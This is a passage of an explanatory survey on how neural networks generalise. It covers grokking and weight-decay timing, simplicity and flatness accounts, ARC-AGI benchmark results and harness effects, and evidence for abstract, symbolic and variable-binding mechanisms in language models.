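Varma and colleagues reply that gradient descent probably has a built-in tendency that has a similar effect to weight decay and adds to it. This would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay, but they haven't tested the idea. The built-in tendency might also be less reliable than weight decay. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay grokked and later lost its ability to generalise, while one trained with a little weight decay remained stable.

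### When the pressure has to come

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, asks whether weight decay matters throughout training or only at certain times. In the task, each of 8 symbols stands for a fixed random rearrangement of 16 keys. Given a key and two symbols, a small transformer must apply one rearrangement and then the other. It trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols and is tested on the other 19, so a network that memorises each pair separately fails the test.

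Training lasted 20,000 steps. Every schedule with weight decay had the same total amount, so the short ones were four times as strong.

| Weight decay applied | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| never | 15% |
| steps 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
| throughout | 91% |

(The introduction puts the last window at chance level, but the results give 73.5%.)

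To explain the timing, Ali uses a simplified model with two paths:

$$f(k,i,j) = \underbrace{M_{ij}\,e_k}_{\text{lookup path}} + \underbrace{(u_j^\top W_2 u_i)\,W_1 e_k}_{\text{rule path}}$$

Here $e_k$ is the vector for the key, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the vectors for the symbols. The lookup path has a separate matrix $M_{ij}$ for each pair of symbols, while the rule path uses the same two matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, for all pairs. Both start small, and each learns at a rate that depends on the size of the other. Halving the initial weights therefore makes the rule path four times slower but leaves the speed of the lookup path unchanged. If weight decay is applied after the lookup path has grown but before the rule path has, it shrinks the stored answers. Errors then reappear on the training pairs, and the rule path grows to correct them.

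The model has two problems. First, the expression in brackets is a single number, so for a given key the rule path can only produce multiples of one vector. The task requires different answers for different pairs of symbols, which the rule path can't give.

Second, the model doesn't explain why the earliest window failed. Accuracy was 15% when weight decay began at step 0 and 93% when it began at step 400. Both windows lasted 5,000 steps, so they share 4,600 of them. Ali's proof that early weight decay has no effect covers only windows that end before the lookup path has grown, which Ali estimates takes 200 to 500 steps. Something else must account for the difference, perhaps damage from weight decay in the first few hundred steps.

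The experiments are also small, with most results averaged over three runs. Constant weight decay scored 91% in one experiment and 77% in another with the same settings. The effect did not appear in modular addition, where constant weight decay led to grokking at about step 700 and limiting it to a window delayed grokking to about step 3,500. On SCAN, a test of following novel commands, no schedule produced any fully correct answers. The timing of weight decay can evidently matter on one task, but the study gives no general rule for choosing it.

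### Simplicity, compression and flatness

Weight decay can't be the general answer to the puzzle of Zhang and colleagues, since their image classifiers did almost as well without it. Researchers have proposed broader explanations, and the most common one appeals to simplicity:

1. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly but disagree about new inputs.
2. Gradient descent tends to find the simpler ones.
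3. Simpler solutions are more often right about new inputs.

The first claim is clearly true. The second has been proved for linear models, where gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and has some evidence in deep networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the third. Classical theory proves that small classes of models generalise reliably, but they know of no proof that a model does so because it is simple itself.

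How simple a model is depends on how one describes it. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one adjustable number, yet the class is so flexible that the classical guarantee doesn't apply. Similarly, the network's solution to modular multiplication looked complicated when researchers analysed it with the frequencies suited to addition, but simple when they used those suited to multiplication. Claim 3 is therefore an assumption that the data match whatever kind of simplicity gradient descent tends to produce. Real photographs apparently match it, but random labels don't.

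Compression makes "simple" more precise. Fix a code for describing models before seeing any data. If a trained model has a description of $L$ bits and the $n$ training examples are independent random draws, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a 500-bit program could describe the rule for modular addition. With 3,830 training pairs and $\delta$ = 1%, the square root is 0.21, so a model that gets every training pair right is at least 79% accurate overall. A table of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits, which raises the square root to 1.54. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing about the table's overall accuracy.

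This theorem holds because any code has only a limited number of short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the data by luck. It doesn't show that simplicity itself helps, because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out about the classical guarantees, a small class made up entirely of complicated models would do just as well. The theorem also doesn't explain why a model with a short description should fit real photographs at all, or why gradient descent should find it.

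The third explanation is that training tends to find flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. On this account, noise in training pushes the network out of sharp minima, and new data shift the loss surface only slightly, so a network at a flat minimum should still do well. Flat minima are also easier to compress, because weights that don't have to be precise take fewer bits to describe.

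In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that flatness can change while a network's outputs stay the same. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ returns every input unchanged if $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, and also if $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 10$. If returning the input unchanged is the goal and the loss is half the squared error, then for an input of 1 the curvature along $w_1$ is $w_2^2$, which is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

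Researchers have since defined versions of flatness that account for such rescaling. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested them on modern networks and found that they did not correlate well with generalisation, but often correlated with training settings such as the learning rate.

### Whether deep networks need a special theory

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that existing theory can already explain these results. In this view, a good learner can use a very flexible class of models instead of a small one, together with a mild preference for some solutions over others, which the paper calls a soft inductive bias. For example, a polynomial with a hundred terms can fit almost anything, but a small penalty on the higher powers will produce a smooth curve when one fits the data.

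Good evidence suggests that the puzzle isn't unique to deep networks. Kernel machines, an older and better understood method, can also fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. The paper finds the same behaviour in a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model. It also cites bounds, broadly similar to the compression theorem, that give meaningful guarantees for models with billions of weights. Unlike the classical bounds, these depend on the solution that training finds, so they can give a good guarantee for real labels and none for random ones.

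This answers the claim that networks contradict established theory when they fit their training data perfectly and still generalise well. It explains less about why gradient descent in a transformer tends to reach some solutions rather than others, or why that tendency suits language and photographs. The paper still describes deep learning as different and mysterious in other ways. All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, so they don't cover transfer to new kinds of task.

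### Whether language models grok

A large language model reads most of its training text only once or a few times, so it rarely spends long at perfect training accuracy before it generalises. It also learns many skills at once. Varma and colleagues expect their ideas about efficiency and learning speed to apply to such models, but they explain that grokking needs a gap between inefficient solutions learned quickly and efficient ones learned slowly. If a language model has many solutions in between, it should improve gradually.

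The most direct evidence for grokking in a large model comes from a 2025 study by Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou of checkpoints from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. They reported that performance on test tasks kept improving after the loss on related training text had levelled off. The timing differed between groups of text. Over the same period, the routes that texts took through the experts became more alike. This resembles grokking, but a levelled-off loss doesn't show that the model has memorised the text, and the study did not identify a rule that replaced a memorised solution.

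Other observations fit the three phases less well. Induction heads form suddenly, but nobody has shown that they replace memorised answers. The narrow rules for arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B developed gradually. The small transformers that Du and colleagues trained on partly wrong sums learned to add before they memorised the errors.

The method that revealed the phases in modular addition doesn't transfer easily either. Nanda and colleagues could measure the rule as it formed only because they already knew the five frequencies the finished network used, and finding those took a great deal of manual work, even in a one-layer model. For most of what a language model can do, nobody knows the finished rule, so researchers can't look for early signs of it in earlier checkpoints.

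## Abstraction and how it is tested

A network that has grokked modular addition represents 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 the same way. It keeps the position of the sum on the circle and drops the two numbers that were added. This is a small case of abstraction, which is forming a representation that keeps what a set of cases have in common and drops what differs.

Interpolation estimates a new case from known cases on either side of it, so it works only when the cases lie on some common scale. If a flat of 50 square metres rents for 1,000 euros and one of 70 for 1,400, then 1,200 is a fair guess for one of 60. By contrast, an abstraction can connect cases that look nothing alike, such as people waiting at a bakery and documents waiting for a printer.

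Neither compressing data nor applying a rule requires abstraction. A ZIP file is shorter than the original document but preserves every detail, and nothing in it helps with another document. A pocket calculator adds any two numbers correctly, but an engineer had to find the rule and build it in.

The easiest kind of abstraction ignores surface detail, as when a reader recognises the same word in capitals and in handwriting. Grouping by relation is harder, since small and large have little in common with hot and cold except that both are pairs of opposites. Forming a new concept from a few examples is harder still, for example when someone watches three moves of an unfamiliar board game and works out how a piece moves.

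### One concept in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues looked for concepts shared across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three cases, along with separate features for the language of the answer. The researchers then changed one of these at a time. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features, the model gave another word for "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the word for "cold". The model therefore represents the relation "opposite of" separately from the words it applies to.

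They also ran the model on translations of the same paragraphs and measured what share of the features active in either version were active in both. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The shared features had stronger connections to English output words than to words in other languages.

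Some features respond to images as well as text. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and for text about it in several languages. Such a representation can lose distinctions that matter, such as the one between an object and its written name. Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found units in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, that responded to both. When they put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

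### Whether the tool produces the concept

Researchers find these features with sparse autoencoders or transcoders, and training these tools to use few units at a time could itself produce features that are shared between languages. Suppose a model represents "small" and the French "petit" along two directions that overlap strongly but not completely. One feature halfway between them describes both fairly well, so a tool with a limited number of features may merge the two directions even if the model's later layers treat them differently.

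Two results from 2025 support this objection. When Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random starting points, about 30% of the features matched. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied autoencoders to untrained transformers with random weights, and the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. So finding a feature with a sensible label is weak evidence that the model has learned the concept.

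Part of the objection does not apply to the bridge feature, because Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoder only on text, so it had no pictures to merge with anything. Interventions also help answer the objection, since they change the original model's output. Clément Dumas and colleagues did not use autoencoders. They copied activations from one translation prompt into another and could change the concept without changing the output language. When they averaged a concept's activations over several languages, the model translated it better. If each language had its own unrelated code, the average should have been useless. This is good evidence that languages share representations of common words, but the models had seen those words many times in training.

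### Skill, prior knowledge and practice

It is harder to test whether a system can form a new concept, because the system may have seen something like the test before. This problem is central to *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. He argued that skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence by itself, since a developer can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. For example, a program can multiply two-digit numbers perfectly by looking up the answers in a table, without any ability to learn.

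Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. Leaving out some weighting factors, his measure is the average over many tasks of

$$\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

Here $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, the part of the solution that the training examples don't supply. $P$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and $E$ is the relevant information it received while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with $GD = 0.6$, and both start with $P = 0.1$. If the first needs $E = 0.5$, it scores 1, and if the second needs $E = 5.9$, it scores 0.1.

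All three quantities depend on the length of the shortest program that does a job, which nobody can compute in general, so nobody can use the formula to grade a real system. Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI (for artificial general intelligence). The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together, simple counting and basic geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next.

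### A puzzle in words

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how each input became its output. Take this invented one on a black background:

- In the first pair, the input has a red square of four cells at the bottom, a blue line of two cells and a single green cell. The output has only the red square.
- In the second pair, the input has a green line of five cells, a red block of three and a single blue cell at the bottom. The output has only the green line.
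- The test input has a blue L-shape of six cells and two separate red squares of four cells each.

"Keep red", "keep the square" and "keep whatever is at the bottom" all fit the first pair, but the second pair rules them out. "Keep the largest object" fits both pairs and gives the blue L-shape as the answer. "Keep the most common colour" also fits both, but gives the two red squares, which have eight cells in total. Most people would choose the L-shape because they see objects before they count coloured cells. The examples alone don't determine the answer, so the test has to assume that solvers share some core knowledge.

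A program can also search for the rule by generating thousands of candidates, running each on the example pairs and discarding those that fail. This test reliably shows whether a rule fits the examples, but it can't distinguish the intended rule from the one about colours. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked reasoning models to state their rules for ConceptARC, a set of similar puzzles grouped by concept. When the grids were given as text, the best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy, but their rules relied on unintended surface patterns more often than people's did.

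### Scores on the puzzles

The best score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%, up from 33%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5% in its most expensive setting. The competition's organisers, the ARC Prize Foundation, concluded in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that progress had required more than scaling up the previous kind of model, and released a harder set of tasks. In July 2026, ARC Prize listed a score of 92.5% on the new set.

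A high ARC score can mean little without an account of the practice behind it. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the IT company Cognizant, reports that a transformer with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles with two attempts each. The model's design preserves the grids' two-dimensional layout, and its training included many altered versions of the example puzzles. It solved about 17% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The model had evidently learned a great deal about the older puzzles, but much of it didn't carry over. Chollet's measure divides by built-in knowledge and practice, so the specialised design and training would both lower the model's rating.

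### Games without instructions

The third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark replaces static grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%.

That percentage depends on how many actions a model takes, so it is not the share of games solved. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the model's, then squared, up to a maximum of 1. The human number comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1% for that level, and one that finishes every level but takes 26% more actions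 than the person on each would get about 63% overall.

Early attempts often failed because the models did not generalise within a game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model correctly identified the immediate effect of an action but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

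Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that gives a model its inputs and manages what it retains between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

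| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The gap comes mostly from run-time memory. It can't come from stored knowledge, because the weights are the same in both columns. With the standard harness, a model loses a rule it has worked out unless it wrote the rule down well. Extra reasoning probably helps it take better notes or work the rule out again. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters, and Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Forming an abstraction and keeping it available are therefore different abilities, and a test of a whole system measures both.

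Better memory doesn't explain the whole improvement between models, because Astra's score was also eight times Sol's with the standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and condensed context, still far below Astra with similar settings. This comparison is rough because Sol's two scores may come from different sets of games. OpenAI's article is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 38.3% is nearly five times Sol's other score of 7.8%.

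A harness can also supply an abstraction that the model did not form itself. With a harness made by hand for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Notes can have a similar effect. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, by Agno, a company that sells software for AI agents, reports that a small Gemini model's score on the public games rose from 37.3% to 96.4% when it received notes on what GPT-5.6, a stronger model, had discovered.

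### What a high score establishes

Astra seems to have formed new concepts from a few examples, which is the most demanding kind of abstraction. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote the mechanics of a game as compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. Stored solutions explain its result poorly, because ARC Prize tested Astra on games that it keeps private. Trial and error in the game also explains the result poorly, because Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

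However, the score counts only actions in the game, not reasoning, so a model can consider thousands of possible rules before it makes a move. A model that needs few actions has learned from little evidence, but it may still have found the rule through a long search.

The other uncertainty is whether a model has already practised on similar games. Opus 5 was the first leading model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out, so its training may have included such games. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give this some support, because Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, which suggests that it recognised the type of game rather than worked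 it out. But Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 5 on a game with a more unusual mix of rules. That result comes from one game in one person's test, and it isn't evidence about Astra. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

### Familiar problems with a change

Researchers can also separate abstraction from recall by altering a problem that models solve easily. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 ordinary tasks with one assumption changed, such as addition in base 9, where 36 + 48 is 85. The method is the same as in base 10, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 was almost always right in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9.

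Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested smaller changes in 2024. They turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. New names made little difference to accuracy, and new numbers lowered it somewhat more. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered it the most, by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, the best reasoning model in the study. For example, when a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, models often subtracted five. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that many of the differences from new names and numbers were small enough to be due to chance, and that the templates tended to produce larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder.

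Tests from 2025 used stronger models and altered problems so that they required a different method. For example, the smallest value of $x^2 - 4x$ is -4, at $x = 2$. If the problem adds that $x$ must be at least 3, the usual formula still gives $x = 2$, but the answer is now -3. Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 hard competition problems in this way, and accuracy fell by 16.5% for o1-mini and 12.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Kai Yan and colleagues changed a single phrase in elementary problems and reported that performance fell by around 60% for o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Shelly Soffer and colleagues altered the old riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because the boy is her son. Their version stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

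In the surgeon error, the model seems to have recognised the riddle and recalled its solution. The error is hard to explain as a lack of reasoning ability, because the question contains its own answer. People who doubt that language models form general abstractions explain most of the remaining failures in the same way. They argue that a model matches a problem to the nearest familiar type, and that better models have more types. Opus 5's weak result on an unfamiliar combination of rules fits this account well.

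Others think the same failures occur because models don't always use the abstractions they have. A model may treat an odd phrase as a typing error, or assume that a number in a school problem is there to be used, as pupils often do. Arithmetic in base 9 is also harder for people who have practised only base 10. The gap between harnesses partly supports this reading, since a model that failed many games solved nearly all of them once it could keep its own reasoning.

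Altered problems would distinguish the two readings better if they were as difficult as the originals, but some changes to competition problems also make them harder. A useful test would pair familiar and unfamiliar puzzles that people without practice solve equally often, and give the model the same memory for both. If the model still did worse on the unfamiliar puzzles, that would be strong evidence for the matching account.

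## Logic and rules that ignore content

A rule of logic is an extreme abstraction, because it keeps only the form of a statement. One such rule infers "x is B" from "all A are B" and "x is A". Someone who reads that all glorps are murbled and that Tavi is a glorp can conclude that Tavi is murbled without knowing what a glorp is. The rule also applies when a premise is false. "All birds can fly" and "penguins are birds" imply that penguins can fly, so the argument is valid even though its conclusion is false.

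A language model can get many such arguments right without using the rule, since the statement that Socrates is mortal probably appears thousands of times in its training data. The way to test whether it uses the rule is to change the words, keep the form, and see whether the model still treats the argument the same way.

### Two kinds of computation

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2021) distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific steps in computation. A content-specific step gives good results only because of what its particular input and output represent. Going straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is such a step. It works because dogs bark, and it can't be used to infer anything about parrots. A non-content-specific step applies one procedure to every input. For example, the same procedure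 leads from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal", and from "all meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat" to "Oleg is skittish".

Shea thinks that basic deep networks mostly take content-specific steps because of what they learn. An image classifier learns to map some images to "train" and others to "cherry", and learning which images show trains doesn't help it recognise cherries. Its weights end up holding a large collection of separate mappings. This is compatible with every unit multiplying and adding in the same way whatever the image, because Shea's claim is about the patterns of activity across a whole layer, which represent trains and cherries.

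He calls it an empirical question which steps are content-specific, and he doesn't rule out other kinds. He mentions evidence that some parts of transformers do fairly general jobs, such as tracking which words refer to the same thing. Induction heads are another example.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain human thought unless they contained a symbol system. Their argument has three premises:

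1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Systematicity requires representations built from reusable parts, and operations that respond to how the parts are arranged.
3. A network either lacks such representations and operations, or has them and is merely one way of building a classical symbol system.

If all three claims are true, neural networks describe at most the hardware the mind runs on, and explain the mind about as well as electronics explains a spreadsheet.

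One reply to the first premise is that people are less systematic than it implies, at least when they reason. They often accept one argument and reject another of the same form. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that people have the general ability but sometimes fail to use it. Some researchers say the same about language models.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's 2023 reply addresses the second premise. They trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented language. For instance, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. The meanings changed between tasks, so memorising them did not help, and the network had to learn how to combine whatever words it was given. On new instructions, it produced the right sequence about 82% of the time, compared with about 81% for people. It failed on a standard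 test that required longer outputs than it had seen in training.

This shows that a network can become systematic through practice, without built-in symbols. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why thinkers are always systematic, and a network that becomes systematic only after the right training doesn't provide one. It would help explain this if ordinary human childhoods supplied the same kind of practice, which is plausible but unproven.

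### Roles and fillers in one matrix

In 1990, Paul Smolensky replied to the third premise by publishing a way to store structure in vectors. Adding up the vectors for the words in a sentence loses the structure, because "cat chases dog" and "dog chases cat" have the same sum. Smolensky's tensor product representation multiplies each word's vector, called the filler, by a vector for the word's role before adding up the results.

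Let the fillers be cat = (1, 2) and dog = (3, 1), and let the roles be chaser = (0.6, 0.8) and chased = (0.8, -0.6). Multiplying each filler (as a column) by its role (as a row) and adding the results gives

$$\text{cat chases dog: } \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dog chases cat: } \begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & 1.8 \\ 2.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matrix by the chaser vector gives the animal that is chasing. The first matrix gives (3 × 0.6 - 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = (1, 2), which is the cat, and the second gives (3, 1), the dog. This is the linear associative memory again, with roles as keys and fillers as values. Retrieval is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length 1.

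The same algebra also provides a content-independent operation. Multiplying the first matrix on the right by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.96 & 0.28 \\ 0.28 & -0.96 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives the second one. These four numbers depend only on the roles, so the multiplication exchanges chaser and chased for any two animals, including ones it has never been applied to.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that "cat" is not really a part of such a matrix. They argued that the word is physically present in a written sentence, and that only things that are present can have effects. No single number in the matrices above stands for "cat". But a later layer can extract "cat" with one multiplication and act on the result, so it is hard to see what a more literal part could do that this one can't.

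### Looking for roles in trained networks

Smolensky showed how a network could hold structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether trained networks do. In one network, an encoder turned a list of letters into a single vector, and a decoder used that vector to write the list backwards. They fitted a formula to the encoder's vectors, using only fillers, roles and a final linear transformation, and then gave the decoder the formula's output instead of the encoder's.

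When each role recorded a letter's position from both ends of the list, the decoder still wrote the whole list correctly at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. The formula failed when every letter had the same role. But a single role worked well for networks trained instead to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order is irrelevant.

McCoy and colleagues also found structure of this kind in seven language models. When they edited the internal representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the other noun, the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for combinations of word and role that they had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, so the model can't be using an unrelated code for each combination.

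The researchers had to choose the roles in advance, and a good fit doesn't prove that the network uses exactly those roles. Their study also describes the representations but not how the network computes them. It is therefore better evidence for structured representations than for the structure-sensitive operations in Fodor and Pylyshyn's second premise.

### Keeping the cup in box A

To apply a rule, a model must attach temporary values to roles. After "the cup is in box A, the key is in box B", a model that stores only a cup, a key, an A and a B can't determine where the key is. It has to bind each object to its box at run time, because the pairing is new and isn't stored in the weights.

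In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models use tags, which the researchers called binding IDs, to track which object is in which box. If the cup is in box A and the key is in box B, the model adds one tag vector to its representations of "cup" and "A", and another to those of "key" and "B". To answer a question about the key, it finds the box with the matching tag. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the two objects' tags, the models answered as if the objects had swapped boxes. The tags can be the same for cups, keys or people, so this operation largely doesn't depend on content.

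Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported in 2025 that a mechanism based on an item's position becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list of pairs. Models then rely partly on the content of the paired item, which is closer to ordinary associative recall.

Binding works much better in run-time memory than in the weights. For example, the reversal curse affects facts stored in the weights but not statements in the prompt.

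### From tokens to variables and back

The most detailed account of a rule over variables comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their main task uses random tokens in one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. For example, the model reads "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and then "ks ixe", and should continue with "ks". Llama 3.1 70B did this correctly 95% of the time after two examples. The researchers found three groups of attention heads that do the work:

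1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example. The third token matches the first, so they mark it as an A, whatever the token is.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern. The earlier examples ended in A, so this one should too.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads look up which token is A in the current example and output "ks".

To show that the first two groups of heads handle variables, the researchers needed pairs of prompts in which the same token stands for different variables. Shortened to one example, such a pair would be "iac ilege iac, ks ixe" and "ilege iac iac, ixe ks". Both examples end in "iac" and both prompts should continue with "ks", but "iac" and "ks" are the A in the first prompt and the B in the second. If a head carries only tokens, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should change nothing.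 If it carries the variable, the copy should shift the model's prediction towards the first prompt's B, "ixe". Copying the outputs of the early and middle heads had this effect.

As Yang and colleagues switched off the most important heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to do the same damage. A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs on some tokens was also more than 98% accurate on entirely different tokens.

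They repeated the search in 12 other models. It succeeded in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but the evidence was weak in GPT-2, which was also poor at the task. The same three stages appeared in analogies between strings of letters and between words. But for word analogies, the heads involved varied more with the relation, which suggests some specialisation by content.

The variables weren't perfectly abstract either, because the outputs of the first two groups still carried some information about which tokens the prompt contained. All these tasks are also short. Matching three tokens requires a rule that ignores content, but it is much simpler than constructing a proof.

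### When training produces a rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked whether symbolic mechanisms depend on attention or on the data. They trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They then took the average difference between the activations for the two patterns at the third token and added it to the activations for a new example. They measured the flip rate, which is how often the network then gave the answer that the other pattern requires.

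| What they varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Different tokens | 100: 5% | 500: close to 100% |
| Patterns, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The networks trained on only 200 examples did not generalise. The networks with 100 different tokens answered new prompts correctly, but their flip rate was only 5%, so they had evidently found a statistical shortcut that did not use the variables. When training continued long past that point, without weight decay, the flip rate rose sharply, much as a rule replaces memorised answers in grokking.

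In another test, some tokens appeared only as A or only as B during training. When this was true of every token, the flip rate fell to nearly zero, although accuracy on similar prompts stayed close to perfect. With a small vocabulary, such networks failed when the researchers reversed the tokens' roles. A network can therefore appear to follow a rule while relying on which words usually fill which role, and ordinary test questions wouldn't reveal the difference.

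Attention wasn't necessary, since a plain feed-forward network, one of the simplest kinds of deep network, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. This is evidence that Shea's observation doesn't describe a limit on what such networks can do. A classifier of trains and cherries learns content-specific steps because its task consists of them, while training on a task in which any token can fill any role favours a rule that ignores content. Li and Webb don't yet know how the plain network carries out its rule. Their transformers also reproduced only the first group of heads from the large models and applied the pattern differently.

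These results give both camps some support. Networks don't need built-in symbols, contrary to what many of their critics claim, but Yang and colleagues point out that the networks apparently succeed by developing symbol processing of their own. Under the third premise, such a network would merely implement the classical system only if it behaved exactly like that system. Content still has traces of influence on the networks' behaviour, which is a reason to expect that they don't match it exactly.

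### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

People judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. "All dogs are animals, all poodles are animals, so all poodles are dogs" seems fine until someone replaces the poodles with cats. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured how often people accepted arguments of each kind:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
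|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

The participants were trying to judge the logic, but believability raised acceptance by 47 percentage points on average, while validity raised it by 32.

In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues at DeepMind found similar effects in language models, and the effects persist in newer models. Leonardo Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the cause in 2025 and found that models represent validity along one direction in their activations and plausibility along another, and that the two directions overlap. Pushing the activations along the plausibility direction changed the models' judgements of validity. The belief effect was stronger in models whose directions overlapped more, and separating the directions reduced it.

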